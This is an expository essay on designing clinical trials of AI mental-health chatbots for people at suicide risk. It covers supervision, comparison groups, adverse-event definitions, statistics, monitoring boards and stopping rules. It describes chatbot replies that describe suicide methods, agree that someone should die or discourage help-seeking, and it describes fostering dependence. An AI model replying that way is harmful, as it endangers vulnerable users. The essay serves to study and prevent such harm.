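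Of the 43 participants who gave Knorr and Ammerman a usable suggestion, 23 said they would be fully comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts only if researchers dropped certain procedures, such as check-in calls, welfare checks or hospitalisation. Three said that knowing the team would check on them made them more comfortable. A trial can't fully satisfy both groups, but it can offer texts instead of calls, reserve calls for more serious answers, and ask each participant at enrolment whom to contact first. It should send police only after trying these options, and should send a mental health crisis team instead where one exists.

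### Other ways of watching a chatbot trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) describes a closely supervised trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. If the chatbot detected suicidal content, it displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. The researchers also checked conversations and were ready to intervene.

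In the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as those giving medical advice. Users sent more than 25,000 messages, an average of about 260 each, so corrections were rare, at roughly one for every 2,000 messages. But one bad reply can do harm, and the count includes only replies that staff noticed and thought worth correcting. Among people with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, and improvements were significantly greater than in the waiting group.

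In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to two weeks with a version of Woebot that either used a language model or followed fixed rules. Software checked every message participants typed. If it found language suggesting a clear intent to harm someone, or a recent act of harm, it offered a list of helplines and did not pass the message to the language model.

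The researchers, all from Woebot's maker, reported no serious adverse events. They reviewed all 2,207 of the model's replies and found none that broke their rules against medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions. The oddest reply told someone with a hangover that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". This is good evidence that the filters worked in an easy setting. But the trial excluded anyone with a suicide plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year, and the filter was designed to catch clear statements. Someone who wrote that their family would be better off without them might have got a reply from the model, and the researchers' rules did not cover the quality of such a reply.

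Other studies rely on delayed monitoring. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) studied 348 active users of Clare, a chatbot that people can text or talk to by phone. Its software directed users in danger to crisis services, but no clinician followed conversations live. Two researchers read anonymised transcripts twice a week, so a worrying message could have gone unread for several days. Such reviews can help developers fix faults, but they come too late for someone in crisis. The researchers did not measure how often the software missed danger or raised false alarms, and they excluded people who reported suicidality from their analysis.

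*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that crisis procedures vary widely and that several studies described none in detail. According to the review, the safety system of the chatbot Clare blocks further use of the app when it detects a safety concern. That prevents the chatbot from making matters worse, but the person may feel shut out for telling the truth. It would be kinder to pause the open-ended conversation and connect them to a counsellor in the same window.

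### What experts recommend

Nock and colleagues developed their consensus statement for studies that monitor suicidal people through phones and wearable devices. Their panel included scientists, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and people with lived experience. Members answered an anonymous survey, met for a day to discuss the results, and then answered a revised version. The researchers counted 70% agreement as consensus.

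| Recommendation | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Tell participants not to rely on the monitoring to keep them safe | 100% |
| Contact participants at high risk directly to assess them | 94% |
| Respond to signs of imminent danger within 24 hours | 94% |
| Respond within 12 hours | 72% |
| Don't exclude people only because their suicide risk is high | 90% |
| Without automatic alerts, check answers at least every weekday | 89% |
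| Ask for a welfare check when risk is high | 50% |

The experts considered automatic messages enough for low and moderate risk, but they couldn't agree on how to tell low, moderate, high and imminent risk apart. They also thought researchers should never remove someone from a monitoring study because their risk had increased.

A 12-hour response limit lets a small team sleep, and it may be reasonable for a survey, which doesn't interact with the person between prompts. An AI assistant, however, may keep talking to the person for all 12 hours. Trials of assistants therefore need either a faster response or a way to restrict the assistant until someone can contact the person.

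Kleiman compares three approaches. Staff can respond to every alert immediately, which is the most cautious option but takes a lot of staff and may expose people to treatment they neither need nor want. They can review answers once or twice a day, which gives participants a chance to use their own coping skills but requires researchers to tolerate more uncertainty. Or they can provide crisis resources and remind participants that nobody is monitoring their answers. *SIMON*, a four-week study of suicidal ideation, took the last approach, arguing that there is no agreed way to judge someone's current risk and that continuous monitoring was impossible because phones uploaded data only over Wi-Fi. Those are real obstacles, but they give a company less reason not to monitor if its assistant is online whenever anyone uses it.

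Researchers often don't report which approach they took. Hudson and colleagues reviewed 89 randomised trials of treatments for depressed people aged 18 or under, among whom suicidal thoughts are common. Forty-nine trials excluded young people because of risk, and only 36 reported monitoring risk during the trial. Of those 36, 12 referred participants to other services or told them where to get help, nine involved the trial's own clinicians, and four ended the young person's participation. Thirteen did not explain what they did.

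Hudson and colleagues think most of the missing information reflects poor reporting rather than poor care. They are probably right, but a team planning a new trial can't copy a procedure that wasn't reported. Ending someone's participation may be less harsh than it sounds, since three of the four trials that did so were testing drugs, and researchers should stop giving a drug that seems to be making someone suicidal.

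### Why a supervised assistant looks safer

When staff correct a bad reply or phone someone in danger, they may prevent the harm that the trial was meant to detect. The results then show how safe the assistant is with staff supervision, which the public may not have when they use it.

Suppose that an assistant, used without supervision, would seriously harm 20 in every 1,000 people. In a trial, staff detect a share *d* of these cases in time, reach a share *r* of the people they detect, and protect a share *h* of those they reach. The trial would then observe:

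observed harm = 20 × (1 − *d* × *r* × *h*)

In an invented example, if staff detect 90% of cases, reach 42% of those people and protect half of the people they reach, the trial would record about 16 cases of harm per 1,000. If they reached 90% instead, it would record about 12. The better a team protects its participants, the more the trial's results understate the danger to unsupervised users.

Supervision can also distort a comparison between two groups. In *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*, a crisis line phoned everyone who scored above a cut-off for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It called 59 of the 207 people who received the program and 37 of the 211 in the control group. The two groups' suicidal thinking did not differ significantly afterwards. If the calls helped, they would have helped more people in the program group, which could have masked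 harm caused by the program.

Participants who hide suicidal thoughts to avoid a call make the assistant look safer than it is. A successful rescue also skews the results this way, but it protects the participant.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by giving the public the same supervision, but this would be expensive. In Sona's second group, 650 people produced 50 conversation alerts in a month. At that rate, a million users would produce about 77,000 a month, or more than 2,500 a day. Ordinary users would probably produce fewer, because the researchers had selected this group for symptoms of depression or anxiety. But general-purpose assistants have far more than a million users, and Glasner and colleagues note that these assistants typically have no human team to respond.

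Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, drew the right conclusion from its results when he told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". A developer that tests an assistant with clinicians on call and then sells it without them is selling an untested product.

Researchers can't ethically let participants deteriorate to see what would happen without supervision, but they can record every intervention, along with the assistant's original reply, and ask independent clinicians what would probably have happened if nobody had stepped in. Such judgements would make the 15 safety interventions and 13 corrections in the Therabot trial much more informative. Researchers can also vary the less critical parts of supervision. For example, staff could read all the transcripts of one randomly assigned group and only the flagged transcripts of another,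 while responding equally quickly to anyone in danger. If the second group fared worse, users whose conversations nobody reads might also be at greater risk.

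## Comparison groups, measures of harm and stopping rules

Suppose three people attempt suicide during a trial of an AI assistant. Clinicians can search the transcripts for replies that made matters worse, but some people at risk attempt suicide even without using an assistant. To find out whether the assistant increased the risk, researchers need to estimate how many attempts would have happened without it. The most reliable way is to randomly assign some participants to something other than the assistant and follow both groups in the same way.

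### What a comparison group can reveal

When Simon and colleagues planned their trial of online skills training, they expected about 4% of patients with frequent suicidal thoughts to attempt suicide within 18 months. Among the patients offered the training, 3.92% harmed themselves. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have called the training safe because this rate was close to what they expected. But 206 people offered the training harmed themselves, compared with 162 in usual care, in groups of about 6,200 each. The risk was 29% higher with the training (plausible range 2% to 64%).

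Reviewing individual cases would not have revealed this. The protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, predicted several hundred attempts and argued that no such review could establish whether the study had caused them.

A comparison group also corrects for improvement that would happen without the assistant. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites a meta-analysis in which depression scores fell by 18% among people in the control groups of therapy trials. If scores stay level in a group using an assistant, the assistant may therefore be keeping people from improving.

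Researchers have to analyse all participants in the groups to which they were assigned. Only 39% of the patients offered skills training actively engaged with it, but Simon and colleagues counted everyone who received the offer. In a chatbot trial, people who find the assistant upsetting may stop using it, so an analysis of regular users would leave out many of those it hurt.

Researchers must also look for harm equally thoroughly in both groups. Software that reads an assistant's transcripts will pick up suicidal thoughts that nobody would hear about in a group without an assistant, which would make the assistant look more dangerous than it is. The main comparison should rely on questionnaires, interviews and health records that cover everyone.

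### Choosing a comparison for people at risk

The usual options answer different questions and create different duties.

| Comparison | What it can show | What researchers owe the group |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Whether using the assistant is better or worse than waiting for it | A short, fixed wait, freedom to seek other help, and the same safety calls as the assistant group |
| Usual care | Whether adding the assistant to existing care changes the risk | No interference with that care, and a referral for anyone who has none |
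| Simpler program | Whether open-ended conversation adds benefit or harm | Accurate content, crisis contacts, and a warning beforehand that they may get the simpler version |
| Assistants people already use | Whether the new assistant is safer than the current ones | The same monitoring and help, even though another company makes the assistant |

Waiting lists are popular because everyone eventually gets the product, and the trials of Therabot and the body dysmorphic disorder app both used one. But waiting may be bad for people. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* analysed 90 studies of school programs to prevent anxiety and depression. In studies of programs aimed at selected pupils, anxiety was 0.37 standard deviations lower in control groups that got no program than in those on a waiting list, possibly because people who expect help soon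 put off helping themselves.

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) cites considerable evidence that waiting lists make therapies look better than they are. In a safety trial, this bias could hide harm, because an assistant that makes people worse will look neutral if being on the waiting list makes them equally worse. The FDA's advisers felt that waiting lists may not be ideal for trials of AI therapy, according to the agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

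There is also an ethical objection to leaving a comparison group untreated. According to *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, the strictest reading of the Declaration of Helsinki allows an untreated group only when the illness is minor and no effective therapy exists. Suicidal ideation is not minor and effective therapies for it exist, so a waiting list for people at risk is acceptable only if they can get other care while they wait.

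Usual care avoids this problem. According to the protocol for the skills training trial, patients in usual care got exactly the treatment they would have had without the study. The researchers never contacted them, and ethics boards waived consent to random assignment because they judged that the programs posed no more than minimal risk. That judgement was reasonable beforehand, since the training came from an effective therapy and patients could decline it, but the results cast doubt on it. It is harder to justify calling an untested chatbot minimal risk, so researchers should ask everyone for consent. Once they ask people about suicidal thoughts, they also have to respond to the answers in both groups, which will probably make usual care somewhat safer than it would be outside the study.

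Many people who confide in chatbots have no therapist, and their usual care is whatever they find online. Kaveladze, Schueller and Mohr (2026), in *Popular Online Content as a Treatment-as-Usual Control*, tried to reproduce this with 916 people who had signs of depression or anxiety. Some completed a short self-help program, some searched the web for help, and others browsed a library of popular videos, articles and infographics. Distress fell over eight weeks, with no significant difference between the groups. But 26% of the web search group dropped out during the task, compared with 5% of the self-help group, so a realistic comparison can lose too many people to be useful.

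Giving the control group a simpler program can help researchers separate the effects of conversation from those of attention and information. *The Bud App*, a protocol for a trial on suicide risk among international students, gives the control group four fact sheets that each take about five minutes to read. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) describes a stricter standard, in which the control matches the product in everything, including the time people spend on it, except the part meant to treat them. A chatbot that follows fixed rules, like the one in the Woebot trial, comes closer to this standard than a fact sheet does.

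Comparing a new assistant with an existing one can cast doubt on a developer's claims. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week study that gave 147 adults a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or only questionnaires. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire group, by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Without the ChatGPT group, the developer could have credited its own method for the improvement.

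Kuta and colleagues told the questionnaire group not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the study. Most volunteers would lose little by this, but someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about wanting to die could lose their main source of support. Researchers should let such people continue, and should record which chatbots they use.

Two assistants can be equally harmful, so finding no difference between a new product and ChatGPT doesn't prove that the new product is safe. For a first trial with people at risk, usual care plus a personal crisis plan seems the best comparison. A larger trial could add a third group that uses an existing assistant.

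### Defining an adverse event

An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a study, whether or not the study caused it. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 scoping review, covered 21 studies from 11 countries. None of the studies defined an adverse event for a generative AI chatbot. Only the trials of Woebot and Therabot reported formally monitoring adverse events, and no study used a validated measure of harms specific to generative AI.

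Studies like these may report no adverse events only because the researchers did not look for them. Kaveladze and colleagues' participants reported no harm, but the researchers acknowledge that their questionnaires had no questions about it. Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* that trials of digital mental health products still have no agreed framework for identifying and reporting adverse events.

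Some researchers have written usable definitions of adverse events. *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management*, a protocol for a trial with British veterans, defines an adverse event as a rise to 2 or 3 on item 9 of the PHQ-9, or a change from mild or moderate depression to severe. This is precise, but it excludes a rise from 0 to 1 on item 9, and the researchers check only at weeks 6 and 10, so they could miss a crisis in week 2. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* has a broader definition that includes worse psychotic symptoms, newly disclosed suicidal ideation and increased agitation, and a facilitator watched every session.

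Other harms develop slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, even when a chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, a protocol for a trial with surgical patients, counts a delay in seeing a doctor as a possible adverse event. This measure would also suit studies of suicide risk, because an assistant may comfort someone just enough that they don't call anyone.

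A chatbot trial could combine these ideas in five categories.

| Category | What to count | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening suicidal ideation | A more serious answer on the C-SSRS than at entry, such as a move from wishing to be dead to thinking about a method | Weekly questions to both groups |
| Self-harm | Any self-injury, suicide attempt or suicide | Interviews, health records and death records for both groups |
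| Delayed help-seeking | Postponing or cancelling contact with a clinician, crisis line or trusted person during a bad period | Monthly interviews and appointment records for both groups |
| Dependence | Repeatedly losing sleep or time with people because of a chatbot, or trying and failing to cut down | Questionnaires to both groups about any chatbot, plus usage logs |
| Harmful replies | Describing a suicide method, agreeing that someone should die, discouraging help or ignoring a clear disclosure | Clinicians read flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest |

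Nobody has tested this set as a whole, and a pilot study might well change the thresholds. Harmful replies need a separate count because they are failures of the product, and some will injure no one. The same reply may still injure the next person who receives it.

Average use is a poor guide to dependence. Birk and colleagues cite data from more than 6,000 young Americans, whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, though a small subset used them for more than 40 minutes. Long use isn't harmful in itself, so researchers should ask the heaviest users in interviews what using the assistant has replaced.

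Researchers often also judge whether the product caused each event. The veterans' protocol uses a separate term, "adverse reaction", for events that have a reasonable possibility of being linked to the app. When participants are suicidal, researchers can easily attribute every attempt to the person's illness, especially if they work for the developer. They should therefore publish the number of events in each group, including events they judge unrelated to the product.

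### The arithmetic of rare events

None of the 80 participants in the trial by Jaroszewski and colleagues reported a suicide attempt. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no attempts among 80 people would be (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. Researchers usually treat a rate as implausible once that chance falls below 5%, so the highest plausible rate is the solution to:

(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 3.7%. Dividing 3 by the number of participants gives a quick approximation. A trial would need about 300 participants and no attempts to show that the rate is probably below 1%, and about 3,000 participants and no attempts to show that it is probably below 0.1%.

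Comparing two groups takes many more people. A standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate in the comparison group and *p*₂ is the rate with the assistant. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at 80%.

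| Rate in the comparison group | Rate with the assistant | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |

If 1% of at-risk people would attempt suicide during the trial without the assistant, and the assistant doubled that rate, researchers would need to know the outcomes of about 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. If a fifth of participants dropped out and couldn't be traced, the trial would have to start with about 2,900 in each group. Simon and colleagues planned for 6,500 in each of three groups to detect a smaller change, a fall of a quarter from a rate of 3.8%.

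A trial with 100 people in each group has little chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of suicide attempts from 1% to 2%. On average, it would record one attempt in the comparison group and two in the assistant group. About 39% of such trials would find no more attempts with the assistant than without it, and some developers would report this as evidence of safety.

Even a large trial can leave it unclear whether a program causes harm. Simon and colleagues also tested a care management program, and the plausible range for its effect ran from a 16% lower risk of self-harm than in usual care to a 37% higher risk. Kuta and colleagues report no adverse events in a study where 44 people used the therapy chatbot. Even with perfect follow-up of all 44, the researchers could have missed a serious harm that affects up to 6.6% of users. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

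Small trials are still useful for finding common problems. If an assistant causes some harm in 5% of users, a trial of 80 people has a 98% chance of including at least one person who experiences it. Worsening suicidal ideation is also common enough for a trial of a few hundred people to detect a large increase. But measuring ideation is an imperfect substitute for measuring suicide attempts, because an assistant might reduce suicidal thoughts in most people and still fail a few of them in a crisis.

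A developer with a small trial should report what it measured, in whom, for how long, and the highest rate of harm the results allow. It could accurately write "None of 80 participants reported a suicide attempt in three months, and the true rate could be as high as 3.7%," but those results would not justify "clinically proven safe." Small trials could together provide better evidence if they defined harms the same way, which is a practical reason to agree on definitions soon. Even combined, though, they wouldn't show the risk to the people most likely to be harmed if every trial excluded them.

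### How a monitoring board works

A data and safety monitoring board is an independent group that inspects a trial's results as they arrive and can recommend stopping it. For a chatbot trial, it should include a clinician who treats suicidal patients, a statistician, a person with lived experience, and someone who understands how language models change. No member should work for the developer or profit from a good result. Before the trial starts, the members agree in writing when they will meet, what they will see and what would make them intervene.

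A statistician prepares the results for the board. The researchers running the trial don't see them, because an early hint that one group was doing badly could influence whom they recruit or how they treat participants. Under the protocol for the skills training trial, the statistician was to report to a National Institute of Mental Health board three times a year, starting 12 months after enrolment began. The reports covered only signs of harm. The researchers saw little point in stopping early for a benefit, because that would have returned everyone to usual care.

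That schedule suited a trial that relied on health records, which can arrive three months or more after a suicide attempt. It would be much too slow for an assistant that talks to participants every night. But each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. If a board checks the results five times and uses the ordinary 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Boards therefore demand stronger evidence before they end a trial for good, but they can accept weaker evidence for a temporary pause because an unnecessary pause does less damage.

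Southwick, Gonzales and colleagues' *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers* (2025) reports a trial of supportive text messages with 1,275 hospital staff, in which a three-member board oversaw safety. *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder* is a protocol for a treatment trial that has no board because the researchers consider the risk low. Kaveladze and colleagues set no stopping guidelines for programs that lasted 10 to 20 minutes. That is defensible for such short programs, but a chatbot trial that runs for weeks with suicidal participants needs both a safety board and a written stopping rule.

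### An example of a stopping rule

The following rule is for an imaginary 12-week trial with 400 people who have recently had suicidal thoughts. Half use the assistant and half receive usual care, and everyone has a crisis plan.

A serious event is a death, a suicide attempt or a hospital admission because of suicide risk. The clinician on duty may switch off the assistant for one participant or for everyone, at any hour, without asking the developer. The clinician must switch it off for everyone if it describes a suicide method, encourages self-harm, or keeps running after the alert system has failed. An independent statistician counts the people in each group who have had a serious event and updates the count within one working day of every report. If the assistant group's count is ever four or more above the other group's, the statistician tells the monitoring board and the clinician on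 duty, and the clinician switches off the assistant for everyone. The board meets within three days of any general switch-off or any death in either group, and may recommend restarting the assistant, changing it or ending the trial. The developer agrees in advance to leave the assistant off until both the monitoring board and the ethics board approve a restart. While the assistant is off, the app shows a crisis number and a button for reaching staff. Staff phone everyone who was using it, starting with those who most recently reported suicidal thoughts, and researchers continue to follow both groups. The developer may make an urgent repair that only blocks harmful replies, but must tell the monitoring board within one day. Before any other change to the model, its instructions or its crisis filter, the developer repeats the simulated tests and obtains the monitoring board's approval. If the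 model itself changes, participants decide again whether to continue. The count of serious events carries over after every update.

The margin of four is a compromise between pausing the trial unnecessarily and missing a real danger. If the assistant has no effect on risk, the rule has a 23% chance of pausing the trial by the time ten people have had a serious event. The chance is 61% if the assistant doubles the risk and 81% if it triples the risk. A margin of five would lower the chance of an unnecessary pause to 11%, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a doubled risk to 41%. The smaller margin seems right because a mistaken pause delays the trial by a few days, while a missed danger may lead to a death.

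A clinician has to be able to switch off the assistant alone, because a monitoring board can't meet in the middle of the night. The developer shouldn't decide when to turn it back on, because the developer loses money and time while it is off. A monitoring board normally only makes recommendations, so before the trial begins, the developer has to commit to following them.

The rule on updates is needed because an AI model can change during a trial, a problem drug trials rarely face. Kuta and colleagues' participants used the free version of ChatGPT, which switched from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini when they reached a message limit. The researchers could not control when this happened. A trial of people at risk should use a fixed version and record which model wrote each reply. If the supplier withdraws that model, the assistant has to stay off until the board approves a replacement.

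The FDA lets makers of medical devices agree with it in advance on some future changes, through a "predetermined change control plan". For products that adapt automatically, the agency would look at the limits on those changes, how the maker will track performance afterwards, and how it will inform users. A trial's protocol can likewise list the permitted changes. The count of events carries over from one version to the next so that a developer can't postpone a pause by releasing a new version, but the final report should also give the results for each version separately.

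### Duties after the study

When a trial ends, someone who has talked to an assistant every night may suddenly lose access to it. In the diary study described earlier, suicidal thoughts rose again after the surveys stopped. Researchers should tell people the end date at enrolment, remind them a couple of weeks beforehand, and help them decide who to contact instead. A phone call in the weeks after the trial would show who is struggling without the assistant.

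Letting participants keep the product can expose them to harm. Kuta and colleagues offered everyone access to the therapy chatbot after the three weeks, and Jaroszewski and colleagues gave the waiting group the app after three months. Both teams promised this before anyone knew the results. With people at risk, researchers should promise access only if the monitoring board sees no sign of harm, and should keep clinicians on call while access lasts.

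Participants may also lose access to the trial's clinicians when it ends. Southwick and colleagues gave everyone information about suicide prevention and mental health support at the end, which is a sensible minimum. Someone who still has active suicidal thoughts needs an appointment with a named person before the trial team leaves, whichever group they were in. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out that everyone in the skills training trial had access to specialist mental health services. Researchers who recruit people without such access have to find them care and budget for it from the start.

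Participants should hear the results in plain language before the developer uses them in advertising. If the assistant increased harm, the people who used it need to be told quickly, and to learn what to look out for and where to get help. If a later review of the transcripts finds a dangerous reply that nobody noticed at the time, a clinician should directly contact the participant who received it. When a trial assigns people without their consent, telling the usual-care group the results is awkward because it also reveals that they were in a study. Researchers and the ethics board should decide before the trial begins whether to tell them.

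The public report should list every category of harm for each group, including those with no cases. It should also give the number of people the researchers lost track of, the model versions and every switch-off. Developers should publish the report even if they abandon the product, because another company may be about to make the same mistake.

US medical device manufacturers must report certain adverse events to the FDA, and clinicians and patients can report serious ones voluntarily. But none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices the agency had authorised by November 2025 was for mental health, and general-purpose assistants mostly fall outside this system. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency's advisers want clear ways for clinicians and patients to report harm from AI therapy devices once they are on the market.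 Developers of assistants outside the system could set up a public register of harm, which would include cases only with permission from the people concerned or their families and would leave out details of suicide methods.
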